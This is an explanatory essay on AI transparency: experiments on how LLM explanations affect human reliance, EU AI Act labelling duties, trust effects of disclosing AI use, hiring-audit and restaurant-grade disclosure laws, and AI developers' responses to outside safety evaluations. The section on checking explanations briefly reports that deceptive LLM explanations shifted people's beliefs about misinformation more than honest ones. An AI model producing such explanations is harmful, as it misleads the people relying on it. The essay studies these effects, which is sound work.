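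Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations written as stories make people more accurate. They gave 320 people recruited online 20 short descriptions each, either of adults who might earn above a certain income or of students who might fail a class. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

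The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, explaining less than 1% of its variation. They did affect how often people followed the model, explaining about 3% of the variation, and the increase was clearest in the group that saw neutral explanations. Further analysis suggested that the explanations led people to follow more wrong predictions, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. About 30% of the people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the model, compared with 23% of those who saw one of the two persuasive versions, but that difference could be due to chance.

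The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance the most, perhaps because people noticed the exaggerated language. A calm, reasonable-sounding explanation of a mistake may therefore be riskier than a pushy one, and a bank would be more likely to use the calm one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports somewhat better results. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. They did not make people measurably worse at overruling wrong advice, but they did not help people tell right advice from wrong either, so they look like a mild version of the persuasive explanation in the loan officer's table.

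### A study whose figures are better than its summary

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, examined a harder situation, in which people cannot check the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25 and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

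The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

If someone accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, her false trust is 40%. The gap in the table below is the difference between the two columns before it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
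|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures don't support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Every type of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. The one-sided argument is the best example of the danger they describe, but it led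 people to accept many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones.

With about 200 judgments in each group, even these differences could be due to chance. Presenting both sides deserves a larger trial because it reduced the acceptance of wrong answers the most.

The study is better evidence of whether people *feel* they understand. Participants said the one-sided arguments helped them see how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have shown how the AI reached its answer. If a bank chose its letters by asking applicants whether they were helpful, it could easily choose the least truthful ones.

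### When an explanation lets people check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in a 2024 article that an explanation is most useful when it helps someone verify the answer, and they found that explanations seldom do. The experiments with language models fit this argument well, because a fluent paragraph about why a student will probably fail contains nothing that the reader can look up.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how explanations and links to sources affect people's reliance on a language model's answers, first in a think-aloud study and then in a larger experiment. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which is what designers want. Contradictions within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, which is an argument against editing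 them out to make the explanation read better.

Telling people how certain the model is may help too, but the evidence is mixed. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People learned when the model was likely to be wrong, but they were no better than the model at finding the right answer. In 2024, Marusich and colleagues found that information about uncertainty did improve people's decisions.

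A loan officer can check the explanation "She missed a payment on 3 March" if it links to the bank statement, and so can the applicant. If the explanation is only "this applicant has an unstable payment history", the officer has to believe or disbelieve it without checking.

Explanations can also be outright deceptive. Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported in 2025 that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. People who receive explanations therefore need some protection beyond their own judgment.

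### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

A label gives people much less information than an explanation, because it indicates only that AI is involved. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required such labels and notices since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

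| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | When this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or altered | Help with standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter the material |
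| Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating | – |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | For text, human review or editorial control together with editorial responsibility |

Each duty also has an exception for systems that the law permits for purposes such as detecting crime, but a chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still identify itself. The information must be clear and reach people no later than their first contact with the system or the content.

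According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to identify a chatbot applies only to a genuine two-way exchange between the AI and a person. A bank's chatbot that helps customers apply for loans would need a notice, unless a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were talking to an AI. Article 50 does not cover the model that scores the application, because it works in the background, although the applicant should eventually learn about it under Article 26. If the bank used software to read customers' emotions during video calls, Article 50 would require it to tell them, but not to explain why.

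The Act defines a *deepfake* as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Film-makers don't have to label ordinary special effects, because audiences don't expect them to be real. An obviously satirical or artistic deepfake still needs a disclosure, but the disclosure shouldn't spoil the work. Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden marking, because people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools.

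The Act also allows some AI-written text to go unlabelled, so readers cannot assume that a person wrote a text without a label. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the Act. Neither do platforms that only distribute what others have made, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has examined its substance, not just corrected its spelling, and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

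National authorities enforce most of these rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Nobody has to label older content.

### The code of practice on AI-generated content

The Act requires marking that is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, but it doesn't specify a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, adds some detail. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments.

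One section of the code covers marking by providers and combines several techniques, including digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to a file that shows where it came from (Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026)). The other section covers labels by deployers and offers a free EU icon in three versions. Anthropic has since described how it will mark text written by Claude. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), experts reject some people's claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

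Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labels. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section on marking, as has Meta, which refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. xAI and Midjourney are not on the list.

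### What happens to trust when people admit to using AI

Labels seem to reduce people's trust in whoever discloses using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people (the authors' summary, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*). The experiments covered supervisors, subordinates, professors and others, in work ranging from writing and data analysis to art. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less if the designer disclosed it (the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

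Schilke and Reimann report that disclosing AI use lowered trust however the disclosure was worded, whether it was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. They attribute the effect to *legitimacy*, the sense that someone is doing the job in a proper and accepted way. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

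In an article on the University of Arizona's website, the two researchers report that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. A professor whose students are likely to find out will therefore overestimate how much trust she would lose by disclosing her use of AI if she compares disclosure with permanent secrecy. The researchers do not know whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

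Other research partly supports this. Elise Karinshak and colleagues found in 2023 that labelling text as AI-generated reduced people's trust in it. But Robert Böhm and colleagues, also in 2023, found that people thought less of generative AI's competence but not of its advice. This difference matters because someone can disapprove of how a professor graded an essay and still accept the grade.

The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, point out that researchers know little about how the level of detail changes a disclosure's effect on newspaper readers. Publishers face this question when they choose between a small icon and a paragraph about which parts of an article AI wrote.

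### Whether a fall in trust is a failure

Judging by these experiments, a company that honestly labels its use of AI loses trust, while a less honest competitor does not. If disclosure reduces trust, people will also be tempted to hide their use of AI, and the public will know less. These are good reasons to enforce a disclosure rule against everyone, but they don't show that labels leave their readers worse off.

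A label can help readers and viewers by lowering their trust. If a viewer stops believing a video after learning that it is a deepfake, the label has worked. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* say that Article 50 aims both to foster trust in what people read and see and to help them "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". These aims can conflict, because calibration means trusting AI content less when it is less reliable than people assumed.

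Schilke and Reimann measured how much people trusted someone who disclosed using AI, but this can't show whether the lower trust was justified. To find out, researchers would need to know which work was good. Suppose they show people AI-written health articles, half of them accurate, and label the articles as AI-written for a randomly chosen group. These hypothetical results show two ways the label could lower belief in the articles by the same amount.

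| | Accurate articles that readers believe | Inaccurate articles that readers believe | Average belief | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Label, and readers become suspicious of everything | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Label, and readers check the claims | 78% | 42% | 60% | 68% |

A survey of average trust would show a 20-point fall in both cases. In the last row, the label helps readers reject false articles while they still believe nearly all the true ones. In the row above, readers stop believing as many true articles as false ones. This general suspicion still brings the share of articles they believe closer to the 50% that are accurate, so their trust is better calibrated even though they are no better at telling true articles from false ones. If 95% of the articles had been accurate, the same suspicion would have left them worse off.

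Researchers would therefore need to measure how reliable the AI's work and the human work it replaces are, how much people believe accurate and inaccurate items separately, and what people do after seeing a label. Opening a source or asking for a second opinion is better evidence that a label is useful than a rating on a trust scale. For professors who grade with AI, researchers could have independent examiners mark the same essays. If the AI's grades matched the examiners' as often as the professor's did, students would have no reason to doubt the grades themselves.

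Even if the grade is perfectly accurate, students might still have a reason to trust the professor less, because they may think that reading their essays is part of the job. Researchers should ask students to rate the accuracy of the grade and the professor's conduct separately. If a label lowers only the rating of conduct, it has given students information they care about, and proof that the software is accurate would not show that their opinion of the professor is wrong.

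### What paid participants cannot show

People in these experiments usually have little to lose. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a fixed $2.50 in their first experiment, regardless of how well they judged the prices. Palod and colleagues added 25 cents for each correct judgment, which is an improvement, but the stakes are still far lower than in a wrong medical treatment or a refused mortgage. With more at stake, people might read explanations more carefully. They might also follow the model more, because a loan officer who wrongly overrules it has to defend that decision to a manager.

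Experiments are also short, whereas a loan officer may work with the same model for months and learn that it misjudges people with seasonal work. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 told participants in some conditions whether their decisions had been right. Three of those tracked how people's use of AI changed over time. The long-term effect of explanations could therefore be better than the averages suggest if they help people learn, or worse if people stop reading them.

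Feedback in practice is often less informative than feedback in a laboratory. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right. A bank gets no such feedback on the people it refuses, so an officer who wrongly refuses self-employed applicants could do so for years without seeing a mistake.

The largest omission is the person affected by a decision. The experiments on decisions and reliance test people who receive advice about apartments, students or exam questions. They do not test whether a refused applicant can find an error in her own file. She has an advantage over their participants because she knows her own finances and has a strong reason to care. Weak results for online volunteers are therefore poor evidence that explanations would not help her. Kizilcec's learners had received real grades, but he measured their attitudes and not whether anyone got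 a wrong grade corrected.

A bank or regulator could test directly whether explanations help refused loan applicants. It could randomly send some applicants the usual letter, some a counterfactual explanation, and some a list of the facts the decision depended on, with a simple way to dispute each one. After a year, it could count how many people in each group found an error, had the decision reversed, or qualified for a later loan. It should also count how many gave up a justified complaint because the letter sounded convincing.

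## Whether disclosure changes what organisations do

If a bank has to publish the share of self-employed applicants it refuses, a refused applicant could benefit even if she never sees the figure, because publication might lead the bank to find and fix a fault in its model. Supporters of public documentation often count on this, but several things have to happen between publication and the fix.

### The steps from publication to change

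In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) call these steps the "action cycle". They studied US laws meant to change behaviour by making organisations publish facts, such as the nutritional content of food or the amount of toxic pollution a factory releases. The cycle has six steps, shown here for the bank.

| Step | In the bank's case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
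| 1. A law requires disclosure | Lenders must publish refusal rates by type of applicant | Lenders decide that the law does not cover their models |
| 2. The organisation publishes | The bank reports that it refuses 40% of self-employed people and 20% of employees | It puts the figures where nobody looks |
| 3. Someone notices and understands | A consumer group compares the bank with its rivals | Every bank uses a different definition |
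| 4. That person or group acts | The group advises self-employed people to apply elsewhere | No other bank is better |
| 5. The organisation notices | Managers see applications fall | They blame high interest rates |
| 6. The organisation responds | The bank corrects how the model treats seasonal income | It reclassifies some self-employed people as employees |

In the last cell, the disclosure changed the bank's behaviour without helping anyone. Fung and colleagues would say it had *effects* but was not *effective*, because a policy is effective only if the changes it causes significantly advance its aim. For example, factories that had to report toxic pollution reduced their total releases, but some may have switched to unlisted and more toxic chemicals, and others only changed how they estimated the figures.

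Information is more likely to change behaviour if it reaches people when they are making a choice, in a form they can use at a glance. People also need practical alternatives. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because few workers could easily change their jobs or working conditions. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere, and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive.

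### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Their model of a successful policy came from Los Angeles County, which had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a grade of A, B or C in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, although cities in the county could choose whether to adopt it.

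Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, measured the effects of publishing restaurants' hygiene grades. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. The grades raised inspection scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The hospital figures were essential because inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive away a restaurant's customers, which would have raised scores even if the kitchens were no cleaner. The fall in illness was evidence that the kitchens had become cleaner.

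*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the evidence does not support attributing the fall in illness to the grades. The original study compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. To take invented figures, if admissions fell by 25% in Los Angeles and 5% elsewhere, this method would attribute the 20-point difference to the grades. That is reasonable only if nothing else affected Los Angeles differently. But Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, and illness there was already falling before grading began.

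Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and applied the original method to other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading policy. They found nearly the same apparent effect there. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) showed that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not significant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation, since it affected the whole region and began to subside too early for the grades to have caused the decline.

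Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so customers probably did respond to the grades. But the best evidence that restaurants became safer no longer holds, and lenient inspectors are again a plausible reason for the higher scores. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil directed at Harvard, mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. By 2019, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grades, and people had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

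A later project in San Francisco provides better evidence for the last step, although its evidence also does not extend to health. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, when the review website Yelp showed hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert about the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive a second.

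### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has tried something similar with software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports how often candidates of each sex and ethnic group succeed:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most successful group

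If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a determined job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in autumn 2023.

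| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without vacancies there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers an employer only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It could therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might not know about the law. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the audit deep in its website, or have chosen not to publish a bad result. An employer with no published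 notice might have emailed it to candidates. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The results employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study said many tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

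It can also be cheaper for an employer not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. An employer that sees a 1% chance of paying this would expect to lose $5,475. A published audit with a bad result could help a rejected candidate win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The city keeps no public register, and some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so later readers could not see whether a tool had become fairer, which is the change the law is meant to encourage.

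Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked data on some candidates' sex or ethnicity, which can hide a serious disparity. Suppose another 50 candidates, in addition to the 200 above, did not state their sex, and only five of them advanced. If all 50 were women, then 45 of 150 women advanced (30%), and their impact ratio was 0.6 instead of 0.8.

The law changed the conduct of at least one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it complied by not using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Nobody knows whether this helped candidates, because employers do not have to publish bias audits of human recruiters.

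### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

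The department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so outside researchers had already found many of the audits for the regulator. Because every company on the list had published something, the review could find flaws in published audits but could not identify companies that had published none.

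The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because a department that receives few complaints will see few violations. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect stricter enforcement. They may be right about employers that publish audits, but an employer that publishes nothing still faces little risk unless a candidate complains.

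This department has improved after published criticism before. In 2019, the New York City Comptroller criticised the department's enforcement of the city's sick leave law, and a follow-up audit found that the department had improved its investigations and its monitoring of fines and restitution. It might have improved anyway, but it had received specific recommendations, and auditors returned to check whether it had followed them.

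The city also discloses its own use of algorithms. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) covers another state audit, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Without an independent count, nobody can tell whether agencies are reporting more honestly or using more AI.

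### Whether AI companies act on outside tests

With the most capable AI models, the cycle often never starts because there are no published results to react to. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published model-specific safety results, and only nine had them by the time of release. The companies may have tested other models privately, but customers cannot respond to results they haven't seen.

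For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then looked for public evidence that companies or governments had responded.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
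| Separate findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 (14%) |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86%) |

To count as a response, a company had to publicly describe a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the finding. For example, if a tester reports that a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison, the company's response counts if it announces that it has added a filter because of the report. It doesn't count if the company adds the filter without announcing it or credits its own staff with discovering the problem.

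The 86% is the share of findings with no public evidence of a specific response, so companies may have dealt with some of those risks in private. The other 25 problems were not necessarily solved, since a company's announcement of a safeguard does not prove that the safeguard works. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

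Outsiders cannot tell what a developer's silence about a finding means, just as they cannot with New York's employers. A legislator could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring developers to answer every serious finding by a deadline, either disputing it or describing the repair, and to let the tester retest the system. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport.

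Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). When an evaluator publishes its recommendations and the developer publishes a reply, readers can judge whether the reply is adequate. Some other agreements let the developer keep bad findings secret, so the public learns only that a review took place.

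Companies can easily weaken promises they have published. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A public commitment still lets reviewers compare what a company promised with what it later did.

### What separates the cases

These cases differ in so many ways that a comparison can only suggest why disclosure had more influence in some than in others.

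| | Can outsiders tell whether the organisation has done its duty? | Who can act on the information? | What does a bad result or a failure to disclose cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes, the card is in the window | Customers, immediately | Lost revenue |
| Hiring audits | Often not | Job seekers, who have few options, and a department that mostly waits for complaints | A fine that is unlikely, or a lawsuit if the published result is bad |
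| Outside tests of AI models | Only if the company describes its response | Customers and governments, but binding action is very rare | Usually no fixed penalty |

The duty to display a grade is easy to check because it applies to every restaurant. New York could make disclosure about hiring software easier to check by requiring every large employer to declare in a public register whether it uses software to screen candidates and, if so, how much weight the software has. Failing to declare would be a violation, and the department could investigate a sample of the declarations.

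A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can choose another restaurant. A job seeker who sees a bad audit can apply elsewhere, but she may need this job, and the disclosure law does not itself require the employer to offer her a human assessment. A bank loan applicant is in a similar position. In both cases, disclosure is more likely to work if it also reaches a regulator who can order a change, which is close to what Bovens means by a forum.

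Restaurants lose money for being dirty, whereas an employer under Local Law 144 may lose more by publishing a bad audit than by hiding it. Lawmakers could protect employers from lawsuits based on audits they publish, which would encourage honesty but take evidence away from people who have suffered discrimination. Greatly raising the chance that a hidden audit is discovered would be fairer to candidates, but the city would have to pay for inspectors.

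### Changes that these studies can miss

Organisations often change before they have to disclose anything. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and that food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. A study that compared conduct just before and just after publication would miss much of this. An employer might likewise have commissioned an audit, seen a bad result and dropped the tool without telling anyone.

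Disclosure can also influence organisations through people other than its intended readers. In Los Angeles, journalists exposed dirty restaurant kitchens, and the county changed its rules within a month, before any customer had seen a grade. Courts act more slowly. A hiring audit from 2024 could become evidence in a discrimination case several years later, so it is too early to say that the New York audits have had no legal effect. Competitors may also react. An AI developer might strengthen its safeguards after reading about a rival's failure, but Casper and colleagues would not have counted this as a response, because they looked for measures that a company explicitly linked to the finding.

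A lack of visible change does not prove that a disclosure rule has failed. But people could defend even a useless rule by appealing to benefits nobody can see, so a rule's supporters should say in advance what they expect it to change and collect the data to check. New York could keep every old audit and ask employers in confidence which tools they had dropped or altered, and why. Researchers could then check whether a tool's impact ratios improved from year to year, and whether they improved more than those of similar tools in cities without such a law.
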